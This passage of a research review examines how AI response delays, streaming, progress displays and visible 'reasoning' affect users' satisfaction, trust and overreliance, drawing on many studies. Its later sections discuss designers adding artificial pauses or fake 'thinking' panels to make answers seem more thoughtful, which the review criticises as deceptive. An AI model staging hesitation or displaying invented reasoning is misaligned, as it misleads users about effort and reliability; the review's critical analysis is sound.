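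Evidence from other employers is more limited. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This is consistent with the idea that faster models alone won't remove the bottleneck, but all the companies were Anthropic's customers, and interviews are weak evidence of how long people wait.

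Hochstein's more basic objection is that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle employee still costs her full salary, while an agent waiting for a reply generates no tokens. If the agent finishes a summary at noon and the worker reads it at two, little is lost unless the customer needed an answer by one.

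## Satisfaction with the wait: length, expectation and feedback

Time per accepted result counts a minute of waiting the same whether the person is calm or increasingly irritated, so it does not measure how the wait feels. Questionnaires about that feeling often mix satisfaction with the wait, which is how content the person is with the time before the answer, and satisfaction with the answer itself. The office worker may resent a three-minute wait and still be delighted with the letter.

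Delay can make people less likely to continue a conversation without changing how they judge the answers. On compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed 324,029 of these conversations to measure the effect of slowdowns caused by heavy load. Slower answers were about as likely to win the vote as faster ones. But each doubling of the total response time lowered the share of visitors who asked a follow-up question, which averaged 23%, by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, in which people typically waited about a minute or longer.

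A vote compares two answers, so annoyance at a wait that both share doesn't affect it. Follow-up questions aren't a pure measure of satisfaction either, because people also stop asking once they have what they need. Still, a company that only asks its staff to rate the answers could easily miss that the waits are putting them off. (Chen and colleagues found a similar drop among ChatGPT users.)

### Why some waits feel longer than others

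The best-known account of how waits feel is David Maister's *The Psychology of Waiting Lines* (1985), an essay for managers of restaurants, airlines and other services. Maister defined satisfaction as perception minus expectation. For a wait, where less is better, this becomes:

satisfaction with the wait = expected wait − perceived wait

A worker's satisfaction with a wait depends on how long it feels compared with how long she expected it to be. She is pleased if she expects to wait a minute and it feels like 40 seconds, but even a wait that feels like 10 seconds annoys her if she expects an instant reply. Some restaurants quote a longer wait than they expect so that guests are glad to sit down early, even though the actual wait is no shorter.

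Maister then listed eight propositions, four of which apply directly to AI tools: waits feel longer when people have nothing to do, when the service hasn't started yet, when they don't know how long the wait will last, and when nobody explains it. The others are that anxious, unfair and solitary waits feel longer, and that people will wait longer for something valuable. He illustrates uncertainty with a patient in a waiting room. If she hears that the doctor will be 30 minutes late, she is annoyed at first and then settles down, but if she hears that the doctor will be free soon, she stays tense the whole time, "afraid to depart and come back". Someone waiting for an AI agent without an estimate of how long it will take is in much the same position.

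Maister offered these as propositions for others to test and supported them mostly with anecdotes, such as one about a hotel that put mirrors near its lifts and got fewer complaints about the wait. Later research supports several of the propositions, at least in part. Chen and colleagues cite Taylor (1994), who found that delays lower people's opinion of a service largely by making them angry and uncertain. They also cite research from 2012 and 2017 on waiting screens, in which signs of progress reduced uncertainty and animations drew attention away from the wait. Zhang and colleagues found that telling people about a delay increased their trust only when they were also given a reason for it.

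Most of these findings concern opinions, attention or trust, whereas Maister's propositions are about how long a wait feels. In nearly all the studies, people gave their ratings after the wait. Don Norman, a design researcher who updated Maister's essay *The Psychology of Waiting Lines* under the same title, considers the memory of an event more important than the experience itself. If he is right, it makes sense to collect ratings afterwards, but they may be a poor record of how the wait felt at the time.

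### What people learn from each kind of display

AI tools use several kinds of display to make waits easier, and people learn different things from each.

| Display | What the person learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Spinner or typing indicator | A reply is supposedly on its way | How long it will take, and what is happening |
| Progress bar | How much of the work is done | Whether the work is any good |
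| Streamed text | The answer so far | How it ends |
| Status messages | The current step, and sometimes interim results | Often, how many steps are left |
| Visible reasoning | An account of how the model is approaching the request | Whether the account is accurate, and when the answer will start |

A progress bar is the only form of feedback that directly addresses uncertainty about the length of the wait, but it requires an estimate of the total work, which is hard to make for an agent's task.

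### Typing indicators and progress bars

A typing indicator can make a large difference, even though it gives people very little information. *From Seconds to Sentiments* (Kim, Shams and Kim, 2025) showed 214 participants, mostly students, a recorded conversation in which a customer books a hotel room through a chatbot. The chatbot replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, with or without the moving dots that suggest typing.

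Without the dots, average satisfaction was 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies, 5.62 after 5 seconds and 4.40 after 20. The dots raised the 20-second score to 5.45, recovering most of the loss, but made no significant difference to the faster versions.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to social presence, the sense of dealing with another person, which was lower when the chatbot was slow and showed no dots. Another, simpler reason may be that after 20 seconds with nothing on the screen, people wonder whether the chatbot has crashed, and the dots suggest that it hasn't.

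Kim and colleagues' second experiment, with 164 participants, used a complaint about unexpected hotel charges. When the chatbot expressed sympathy, people were more willing to use such a chatbot after a moderate delay (5.80) than after none (4.44). Without sympathy, a moderate delay did not make people more willing, and a long delay made them less willing. Kim and colleagues think that instant sympathy seems insincere. Expectations of speed may therefore depend on the content of the message as well as on who sends it.

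The evidence is better for customer service than for work. In both experiments, people watched someone else's conversation and had nothing else to do. An employee with other work to do might not care much about the dots, or might not see them because she has already switched to another window.

Brad Myers argued in 1985 that progress bars are important, and Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, cite his work as evidence that they make a system seem more responsive. But progress bars can only help if people notice them. For *While We Wait* (2025), Lee, Yadav and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had used AI image generators and found that they rarely noticed the progress bars and other signs that an image was on its way. They generally accepted the wait and sometimes valued it, because they saw it as part of the creative process.

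This fits Maister's formula, since a wait that people expect causes little disappointment. But people may be less patient with a routine email, and eleven interviews can't establish how common the attitude is.

The preferred response time may also depend on age. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* (Wang and Lo, 2025) reports an experiment with 160 people in Taiwan. Young adults preferred a chatbot that replied in about 3 seconds, while adults aged 56 to 81 preferred one that took 10 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was meant as a companion, so the result is weak evidence about older employees who need an answer for their work.

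### Streamed text

Streaming ends what Maister would call the wait for the service to start, and it gives people something to read. It can also affect how they judge the answer. To save computing power, compar:IA sometimes responded to a repeated question with a randomly chosen stored answer from the same model. New answers to these questions were streamed and took a median of 4.3 seconds to finish, while stored answers appeared in a median of 0.3 seconds.

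Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received clear votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. These texts won 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters were also more likely to call a text superficial or incorrect when it appeared all at once.

Faster delivery made people less satisfied with the answer. They may take visible writing as a sign of effort, or they may find it easier to follow, and the data can't separate these explanations. Part of the drop in satisfaction came from the contrast with another answer still being written alongside, but instant answers also got fewer approving reactions even when both answers appeared at once. Many of the questions were short and common, such as what the capital of France is. A worker who needs a figure for a report may be happier to get it instantly.

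The speed of the text also matters. In the experiment *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou et al., 2025), 297 people watched AI text appear at different speeds. Participants found 600 words a minute, slightly faster than average reading, more comfortable than 160 or 6,000. They also rated the text slightly higher at that speed, but didn't like the tool significantly more.

Claude Sonnet 5 generates 79 tokens a second, or about 3,600 words a minute at the same conversion rate, which is six times the most comfortable pace. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes matching the stream to people's reading speed, which would free computing resources. Crowdworkers in that study adjusted the speed until it suited them, and their preferences varied. But slower text would delay anyone who needs the whole answer before using it.

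Comfort may also matter less when people have to think about the text. According to Chen and colleagues, Jin and Gong (2026) found that people accept AI responses more readily when the text appears word by word rather than line by line, because they feel more immersed. The effect was weaker when people needed to understand the content.

### Status messages from an agent

The best evidence on status messages comes from Kirmayr and colleagues. They had 45 employees of a car company sit in a mock-up of a car and give spoken instructions to an assistant. In one task, the assistant took 26 seconds to plan a route with a stop at a restaurant. In the other, it took 45 seconds to find a contact, look up his address in an email, check the battery and add a charging stop if necessary.

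In the silent version, the assistant confirmed the request with a click and a message that it was planning, then gave no more information until the final answer. In the other version, it reported its plans and interim results about every five seconds, by voice and on the screen. Both versions took the same amount of time. Every participant tried both, sometimes while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

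| Perceived speed, from 1 (very slow) to 7 (very fast) | Silent until the end | Plans and interim results |
|---|---|---|
| 26-second task | 4.10 | 5.19 |
| 45-second task | 3.62 | 4.97 |

The 45-second task with updates seemed faster than the 26-second task without them. This large effect is fairly direct evidence that information can make a wait feel shorter. It also fits the spoken-conversation experiment described earlier, in which natural fillers made characters seem quicker to respond.

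The other effects were smaller. Trust rose by about 0.3 points on a 7-point scale, and people rated the overall experience somewhat higher. Task load fell by about 4 points out of 100. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected task load to rise because the updates gave people more to listen to. Most of the fall came from lower frustration, while mental demand and time pressure didn't change significantly.

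The experiment can't show which part of the updates helped. Kirmayr and colleagues argue that the content matters and that a bare "working on it" wouldn't be enough, but they didn't test a message like that. The updates also changed the answer by spreading out information that the silent version delivered in a single block, a "complete dump" that one participant found harder to absorb. The researchers also told participants that the study was about feedback, which may have made them pay more attention to it than they normally would.

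In interviews afterwards, most participants wanted plenty of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. They wanted the detail back for unfamiliar, ambiguous or risky requests, such as sending an email, but not for choosing a fast-food restaurant. During music or conversation, some wanted a single summary at the end, while others still wanted every update. Many asked for a way to mute the assistant.

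Office workers would probably also want more detail about an agent that emails customers than about one that sorts files. The effect on perceived speed is harder to transfer to office work, because Kirmayr and colleagues limit their advice to waits of up to about a minute and expect constant updates over many minutes to overwhelm people. They also warn that updates could interfere with other work that uses the same channel, such as writing while an assistant reports in text.

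### Visible reasoning

Reasoning models often show some of their working, or a summary of it, before the answer starts, which gives people something to read during the part of the wait that reasoning adds. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a display affects people's opinion of a chatbot. The 234 participants told it about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. Some got only a short suggestion. Others first saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds, with a statement that stressed either emotional support or expertise.

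The emotional statement made the chatbot seem warmer (4.7 versus 4.0 out of 7) and more empathetic. The expert statement raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Neither statement made the chatbot seem significantly more competent or made people significantly more eager to use it again. Some participants liked feeling that it was taking time over their problem, but one was "irritated because it took too long".

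A model wrote the panel's statement separately from the suggestion, so the panel didn't contain any real reasoning. The instructions for the suggestion were the same for everyone. People therefore trusted the chatbot more because of text that gave them no information about how it reached its advice. This is a reason not to treat satisfaction with a reasoning display as evidence that the reasoning, or the answer, is sound.

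Real reasoning may be more useful, especially if people can act on it. Cox and colleagues describe a study by Pang and colleagues in which people who could inspect and edit a model's reasoning while making decisions felt more in control and more aware of the model's assumptions. But in another study they describe, by Wang and colleagues, people were more satisfied with references after the answer than with step-by-step reasoning or no explanation. An office worker may find a link to the contract clause more useful than a page of reasoning about it.

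### When a pleasant wait costs more time

A good progress display can keep a person watching when she would be better off doing other work. Suppose an agent needs four minutes to compare suppliers' contracts, and the worker also has invoices to process. She might work on the invoices for three of those minutes if the agent shows only a spinner and plays a sound when it finishes, but watch the whole time if it shows every step live.

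| | Spinner and a sound | Live display |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and checking | 3 min | 3 min |
| Waiting time lost | 1 min | 4 min |
| Finding her place again | 0.5 min | 0 min |
| Her time per run | 4.5 min | 7 min |
| Satisfaction with the wait, out of 7 | 4 | 6 |

The live display is more satisfying but takes two and a half minutes more of her time per run, or 25 minutes over ten runs. If her company chose between the displays by satisfaction survey, it would pick the slower way of working. Something like this may already happen, since participants in Pu and colleagues' study left less often when they had more to watch.

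Watching may let her catch a mistake early. Suppose that some runs start in the wrong direction. With the spinner, she discovers this only when she checks the result, and she loses another 4.5 minutes to a second attempt. With the live display, she notices after a minute and spends half a minute on a correction before the agent starts again, so she loses only 1.5 minutes. But watching saves time overall only if more than five runs in six go wrong. The case for watching is much stronger if a mistake could do damage before the run ends, for example if the agent can send emails or delete files.

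A better display might show the plan in the first half minute, before she starts on the invoices, followed by a message that she can leave. It would alert her if the agent had a question, got stuck or finished. She could catch many wrong turns without watching the whole run, and the task would still take about 4.5 minutes of her time. Unlike Maister's patient, she wouldn't be afraid to go away. Researchers usually test such displays on people who have nothing else to do, and in such a test this design would probably score lower than the live display.

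How well satisfaction indicates efficiency therefore depends mainly on whether the person could use the waiting time for something else. During a five-second wait she can't do much else, so a display that makes the wait more pleasant takes almost no time away from other work. When the wait is four minutes, a company also needs to measure how much of her time each result takes and what other work she gets done. Kirmayr and colleagues collected only ratings, so even their driving task doesn't show whether the updates helped or hurt people's steering.

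Efficiency isn't a complete guide either. If the spinner irritates the worker so much that she goes back to comparing contracts by hand, which takes her an hour, the display that wasted two and a half minutes would have been the better choice.

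## Delay read as effort: why slower answers can be rated better

A delay can change what people think of the answer as well as how they feel about the wait, and the change isn't always for the worse. The argument that a slower answer can seem better goes like this:

1. People take a longer wait as a sign of more effort.
2. They take more effort as a sign of higher quality.
3. A delay can therefore raise perceived quality, even if the answer is no better.

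Psychologists call the tendency to judge quality by effort the effort heuristic. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment by Kruger and colleagues in which people judged two paintings by the same artist. Some read that the first painting had taken 18 hours and the second 4, and others read the reverse. Both groups thought more highly of the painting that had supposedly taken longer.

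With AI, the heuristic is sometimes right. If the office worker waits 150 seconds because Claude Sonnet 5 is reasoning about her letter, the extra work often improves the answer. But she usually can't distinguish this from a delay caused by the provider's busy servers, which is unrelated to the answer's quality.

### The labour illusion

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that people value a computer service more when it seems to be working hard for them, even if they get the same result. Buell and Norton call this tendency the labor illusion.

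In most of their experiments, people searched for flights on a simulated travel site. Some saw the results at once. Others waited with a progress bar, and some of these also saw a running list of the airline sites that the computer was supposedly searching. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, in an experiment with 143 people who all got the same flights:

| What people saw | Wait | Value of the service | Effort by the website |
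|---|---|---|---|
| Results at once | None | 4.76 | 5.07 |
| Progress bar only | 30 s | 3.82 | 4.59 |
| List of sites first, then a progress bar | 30 s | 4.49 | 4.75 |
| Progress bar with a running list of sites | 30 s | 5.13 | 5.50 |

In this experiment, people rated the service highest when they could watch it work and lowest when they waited with only a progress bar. They thought the website with the progress bar had made no more effort than one that answered immediately.

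Another experiment asked 118 people to try an instant site and a slow one and choose between them. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. With only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60. The claim in *The Labor Illusion* that people can prefer a website that makes them wait therefore depends on the site showing its work. When Buell and Norton varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, the value people saw in the service tended to fall as the wait grew.

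The amount of work mattered little, since people valued a search of 3 sites about as much as a search of 36. The quality of the result mattered more. On a simulated dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got an unattractive match rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for those who got an equally unattractive match at once. People might likewise rate an AI tool lower if it displays a minute of reasoning before a poor answer than if it gives the same answer immediately.

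The participants were consumers in pretend searches, so the exact numbers don't apply to office work. But an AI that shows only a blinking cursor while someone waits is more like the progress bar than the list of airlines, so this evidence suggests that the delay would make its answers seem worse.

### A later first word in an AI chat

Yet in the experiment by Tan and colleagues described earlier, a silent delay made answers seem better. The chat window showed only a pulsing cursor until the first token appeared, 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each request. Each of the 240 crowdworkers was given one of these delays for the whole experiment. They did either three creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for a school platform, or three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist. At the end, they rated the assistant's responses as a whole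 on seven statements, each from 1 to 7.

Thoughtfulness ratings averaged 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Ratings at both longer delays were significantly higher than at 2 seconds, but didn't differ significantly from each other. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. The usefulness rating at 20 seconds didn't differ significantly from either, although the paper's abstract groups the two longer delays together.

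The delay did not significantly affect the other five ratings (clarity, relevance, understanding, trust and whether the responses met expectations). Nor did it significantly affect workload or how often people prompted the assistant or copied its text. Delay had similar effects for creation and advice.

These effects are small, at about 0.3 standard deviations for a third of a point, and even the fastest answers scored well. Testing seven ratings also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A strict correction multiplies each p-value by seven, which raises the p-value for the overall effect on thoughtfulness to 0.049, just below the usual 5% limit, and the one for usefulness to about 0.2. The evidence for an effect on thoughtfulness is therefore stronger than the evidence for an effect on usefulness.

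The participants' comments support the idea that people see a delay as a sign of effort. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 attributed it to the AI thinking or processing. But 63 said it made little or no difference to them. Some suspected a fault, including one who began to "question if my internet cut off".

GPT-4o answered each participant's own prompts live, so people saw different texts. However, Washington Square News (2026), a student newspaper at New York University, where most of the researchers work, reported that the output was identical whatever the delay. NYU Tandon's release, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, also quotes Tan as saying that a pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful.

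Random assignment should even out such differences on average, but the delay itself could still have changed the prompts. Twelve participants said they had adapted their prompting to the wait, and seven of them had the 20-second delay. One put as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid a second round. Fuller prompts often get better answers, so the slow assistant's higher ratings may partly reflect better answers. Tan and colleagues counted the prompts but report no independent rating of the answers.

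They also excluded 63 people after assignment because their typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended. An extra half second was therefore enough to exclude someone from the 2-second group, while someone in the 20-second group could wait an extra four seconds. If people with slow connections are also harder to please, removing more of them from one group could shift the averages. The final groups were almost equal in size (79, 80 and 81), which is mildly reassuring.

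### Intercom's test with real customers

Intercom, which sells a customer-support chatbot called Fin, tested added delays in real support conversations. *Slower Feels Smarter* (Tabacof, 2025) reports that the company left 90% of conversations at normal speed and added 5 seconds to 4%, 10 seconds to 3%, 15 seconds to 2% and 20 seconds to 1%. The company chose these shares to match the natural variation in Fin's speed, so that nobody would notice the test.

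The share of conversations that counted as resolved rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase came from "assumed" resolutions, in which the customer gets an answer, gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a human. That description fits a customer whose problem is solved, but it also fits one who has given up. A made-up example shows how a slower bot can improve its resolution rate without helping anyone:

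| What 100 customers do | Normal speed | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Click "that helped" | 20 | 20 |
| Leave silently with the problem solved | 20 | 20 |
| Leave silently with the problem unsolved | 10 | 12 |
| Ask for a human | 50 | 48 |
| Counted as resolved | 50 | 52 |

Two people who would otherwise have asked for a human left because of the delay, and the company records them as two more successes. Intercom had expected assumed resolutions to rise for this reason.

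"Confirmed" resolutions, in which the customer also clicks that the last answer helped, unexpectedly rose by 0.4 points at the longer delays. Negative feedback didn't increase. Two further experiments gave similar results, one of them with an older and much faster bot. Tabacof thinks the best explanation is that a longer wait makes the reply seem more human or more effortful, and mentions complaints that Fin answers emails suspiciously fast.

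That may be right, but customers giving up could also explain part of this increase. If a customer clicks that an answer helped, then asks another question and ends up with a human, the conversation doesn't count as resolved. It would count if slow replies had discouraged her from asking the second question. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues found that people ask fewer follow-up questions after slow answers. Intercom's satisfaction survey, a more direct measure of what customers think of the service, showed no clear change.

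Another Intercom result doesn't fit the labour illusion. When Fin showed detailed messages about what it was doing, confirmed resolutions fell slightly, whereas Buell and Norton's experiments would predict a rise. Tabacof takes this as evidence that people's idea of how Fin works affects their feedback. It may also mean that delay helps a support bot by making it seem human rather than hard-working.

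Intercom charges clients by the resolution, so a slower Fin could have earned it more money. It made Fin faster anyway because it thought clients would rather give their customers a better experience than have slightly more resolutions. By March 2025, the median time to first token was 7 seconds, 60% below its peak. That puts the peak at about 17 seconds, so the main test probably compared long waits with longer ones and is weak evidence that an answer after 2 seconds comes too soon.

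### Predictions that lose trust when they are slow

Efendić and colleagues found the opposite for algorithms in seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged predictions about students, sales or football matches, supposedly made by a colleague or an algorithm. They thought a slow prediction was more accurate than a fast one if it came from a colleague, but less accurate if it came from an algorithm.

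In the third study, 486 people rated the accuracy of sales forecasts from 1 to 7. A colleague's forecasts scored 4.85 when slow and 3.34 when quick, while the algorithm's scored 4.69 when slow and 4.91 when quick. Slowness lowered the algorithm's ratings much less than it raised the colleague's, but it lowered them in most of the studies.

Participants thought the slow algorithm had put in more effort, but they didn't take that effort as a sign of accuracy. Most (79%) considered forecasting easy for an algorithm, while 81% considered it difficult for a human. Someone who expects a calculation to be easy for an algorithm has no reason to think better of the answer because it took longer.

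The distrust also affected people's choices. In the last study, 200 people chose three football predictions to bet on, with a small bonus for each correct one. The algorithm had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds to make some predictions and 11 to 13 seconds to make others. People picked a fast prediction 63.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if speed made no difference. Americans, who knew less about English football, did so more often than Britons (68% against 59%). This suggests that people rely more on speed when they are less able to judge the answer.

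Repetition strengthened the effect. In another football study, some people saw only slow predictions and others only fast ones. The slow algorithm scored 0.44 points lower on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the twelfth. A worker who consults the same slow forecasting tool every day might therefore trust it less and less, even if its forecasts are good.

But participants in these studies only read that a prediction had come "after a long pause", or saw a number of seconds, and didn't wait themselves. Reading about a delay draws attention to it, whereas a third of Tan and colleagues' participants didn't notice a 9-second wait. Most of the studies also used an imaginary task. The results therefore show how people interpret slowness when someone points it out, which isn't quite the same as how they react to it at work.

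### What could explain the different results

The findings conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions. In Tan and colleagues' study, people found slow answers more thoughtful but not significantly more trustworthy. In Efendić and colleagues' study, people thought a slow algorithm made more effort but was less accurate. Both groups took delay as a sign of effort, but not of reliability. That leaves a smaller disagreement about whether delay lowers trust or leaves it unchanged.

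Expected difficulty could explain the rest. People may think that a computer can forecast sales instantly but needs a moment to advise someone on a career change. Efendić and colleagues tested this by telling people how difficult each prediction was. People considered slow predictions more accurate when the task was difficult, but preferred fast ones or saw no difference when it was easy. However, these results pool judgements of human and algorithmic predictions, and only about 50 people in each of the two studies judged an algorithm. Among them, speed had no significant effect overall.

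Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, gave 116 students advice from an AI that responded quickly or slowly. Students were less reluctant to use the advice when the AI responded slowly, both in tasks that people solve by intuition and in tasks that need careful thought. This complicates the explanation that difficulty decides whether delay helps, since the intuitive tasks might then have shown the opposite. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, because tasks that are easy for a person, such as recognising what is in a picture, can seem hard for a computer.

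Conversation may also matter, because people who are chatting expect pauses. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, in *Faster is Not Always Better*, found that a chatbot seemed more human and left people more satisfied when it took longer over more complex messages. A forecasting program that returns a number has no such conversational role. Their later paper, *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (2022), identified previous experience with chatbots as one reason studies of delay disagree. Experience can't fully explain the disagreement, since all of Tan and colleagues' participants used AI assistants at least once a month.

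Delay is not always welcome in conversation, either. When Maslych and colleagues studied spoken conversations, 31 of the 54 participants picked a character that answered after 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and most of them disliked one that took 6.5 seconds. A 6.5-second pause is an awkward silence in speech, while a 9-second wait in a written chat can pass for thinking.

The length of the wait alone can't explain the conflict, because Efendić and colleagues' last study and Tan and colleagues' experiment compared similar delays, a few seconds against roughly ten, and got different results. Longer waits probably help only up to a point. Answers that took 20 seconds seemed no more thoughtful than those that took 9, and at 20 seconds more people mentioned frustration or a possible fault. Nobody in these experiments waited the three minutes that a reasoning model can take at maximum effort,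 so we can't assume that such a wait would make an answer seem even more thoughtful.

Chen and colleagues' votes on the French comparison site come from ordinary use. When a busy provider slowed an answer down, doubling the time it took changed its chance of winning by somewhere between a fall of 5.4 points and a rise of 1.4, so a large bonus for slowness is unlikely. The votes show that slow writing does little or nothing to improve an answer's chances, but they don't test the silent pause that Tan and colleagues studied. The site holds back both answers until both models have started, so a late first word delays both equally and can't favour either.

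None of the experiments tested these effects on employees doing their own jobs, so they support only a cautious prediction about people at work. A pause of several seconds may slightly improve a worker's impression of written advice or a draft, but it may make her doubt a figure she thinks a computer should produce instantly.

### Adding delay on purpose

If waiting a few seconds can improve ratings, designers could add delays. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing assistants and research tools might deliberately pace responses, depending on the task. They also cite a discussion of "benevolent deception", the practice of misleading users for their own good.

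The case for this is strongest when people would otherwise ignore good advice for a bad reason. Efendić, in *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences*, recommends that managers calibrate the response time of accurate algorithms so that staff trust them more. For forecasts, his own results favour a faster response. For written advice, the same reasoning could favour a slower one. (A separate argument, which Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, consider for decisions such as parole, is that a delay gives the person time to think.)

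If a delay raises confidence in an answer, it does so for wrong answers as well as right ones. Tan told Washington Square News that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Tan and colleagues worry most about novices, who know too little about the subject to notice that a slow answer is no better than a fast one. They also cite Shi and colleagues, who call such staged hesitation "performative deliberation" and class it as a deceptive design.

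This risk is unconfirmed so far. Tan and colleagues found no significant change in trust ratings, and they didn't measure whether people accepted more wrong answers. But users can't see how much of a delay is real, so they couldn't protect themselves if the risk turned out to be serious.

Telling users about the delay would be more honest, but it might also remove the benefit. Chen and colleagues expect that if people value visible writing because it looks like effort, the effect should weaken once they know that software sets the pace. By the same reasoning, an artificial pause would help only while users misunderstood it, and a company that explained it would just be wasting their time.

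A support bot's delay may also mislead customers into thinking that a person is typing. Tabacof describes other ideas for making Fin seem more human, such as removing unnecessary references to "AI agent", and notes that California forbids bots from misleading people about being artificial in order to sell them something.

Raising the delay from 2 seconds to 9 also adds just under five minutes of waiting a day for a worker who sends 40 requests. For a company with 100 such workers, that is nearly eight hours a day for answers that seem a third of a point more thoughtful. Chen and colleagues conclude that their results don't support adding delay, partly because workers asked fewer follow-up questions. A worker who stops asking too early may send out a worse letter and still think well of the assistant.

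People can place unearned confidence in a slower model even if nobody adds a delay. Suppose a company asks its staff to compare a fast model with a reasoning model that takes 9 seconds to start. The reasoning model may score higher because its answers are better, because the wait made them seem more thoughtful, or both. To test these explanations, the company could save both models' answers to the same requests and show them to staff without naming the models, after the same delay and with the text appearing at the same speed. If the reasoning model no longer scores higher, its earlier lead came from the wait or the name.

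## Whether waiting makes people check the AI more carefully

A delay can make an answer seem better than it is, but it also gives people time to think. Some researchers therefore expect delay to make people more critical of AI. Their argument has three steps:

1. If a suggestion arrives after a pause, the person can form her own view first.
2. She then notices if the suggestion differs from her view, and looks for the reason.
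3. She therefore rejects wrong suggestions more often.

If waiting makes people check the AI more carefully, it reduces overreliance, which is accepting a wrong AI suggestion that the person could have rejected. But people who take a delay as a sign of effort and quality should accept more suggestions, including wrong ones. People may also distrust slow algorithms, as Efendić found for predictions, and so accept fewer suggestions, including right ones. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities only if it measures how often people accept right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

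| How people respond to a delay | Right suggestions they accept | Wrong suggestions they accept |
|---|---|---|
| They check more carefully | As many or more | Fewer |
| They take it as a sign of quality | More | More |
| They take it as a sign of trouble | Fewer | Fewer |

### Planning during a lockout

The idea that people think more when a computer makes them wait is older than AI assistants. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) predicted that people would plan more if each action took more time or effort. In one experiment, people solved the eight-puzzle by sliding numbered tiles around a small grid to put them in order. When the computer locked them out for a while after every move, they planned more and found shorter solutions. Another experiment gave the same result with a task similar to office administration.

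The participants in these experiments were planning their own moves, not judging advice. The results show that people can use an enforced delay well, but not that they catch more of an AI's mistakes. They are more relevant to how people write requests, since some of Tan and colleagues' participants put more into each prompt when answers were slow.

Much longer lockouts can also help. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971), 20 people solved a planning problem on an early interactive system, and 12 of them were locked out for several minutes after each set of results. Those with a 5-minute lockout did better work in less time than those with free access. An 8-minute lockout was disruptive, especially for experienced users. The groups were too small to show whether the benefit ends between five and eight minutes, or where.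 Some people with free access felt pressured to respond before they were ready, which a lockout would prevent.

### Slow algorithms and forced waits

Park and colleagues tested the claim more directly in several experiments, online and in person. People did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from a faster or slower algorithm. When the algorithm was slower, they followed good advice more and bad advice "somewhat less". More careful checking would produce this pattern, but general trust or distrust of slow algorithms would not. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's.

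The weaker effect was on bad advice, which is the one that matters for overreliance. The tasks also suited the purpose, because someone looking at a picture can easily make her own estimate while she waits. (Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports the same experiments, so it doesn't count as a replication.)

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a wait as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick, habitual judgement and make people think. Doctors use similar methods, such as checklists and time-outs before a diagnosis. The study's 199 crowdworkers saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

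In the waiting design, people saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. In the other two, they either made a decision first and could then revise it, or had to click a button to see the suggestion. The comparison group got the suggestion and an explanation immediately. These are the results for the questions on which the AI chose the wrong ingredient:

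| | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Three forcing designs combined | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% |

Together, the three forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, or a quarter, though people using them still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. The designs didn't differ significantly from one another. The 16-point reduction doesn't show the effect of the 30-second wait alone, because it combines the wait with two designs that required people to do something.

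The forcing designs also didn't improve overall performance. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts their accuracy when the AI was right at 67% with the forcing designs and 72% without. People seem to have become more sceptical of all the suggestions, as well as better at spotting the wrong ones.

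On a 5-point scale, people also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They trusted these designs less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were less willing to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant. Across all the designs, people handled wrong suggestions best with the systems they liked and trusted least. Choosing a design by user ratings could therefore increase overreliance.

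People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. Their overreliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. But the people who enjoy demanding thinking were also the ones who trusted the forcing designs significantly less. Participants did a short online task with little at stake, so the effects at work could be much larger or smaller.

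### What people do with the pause

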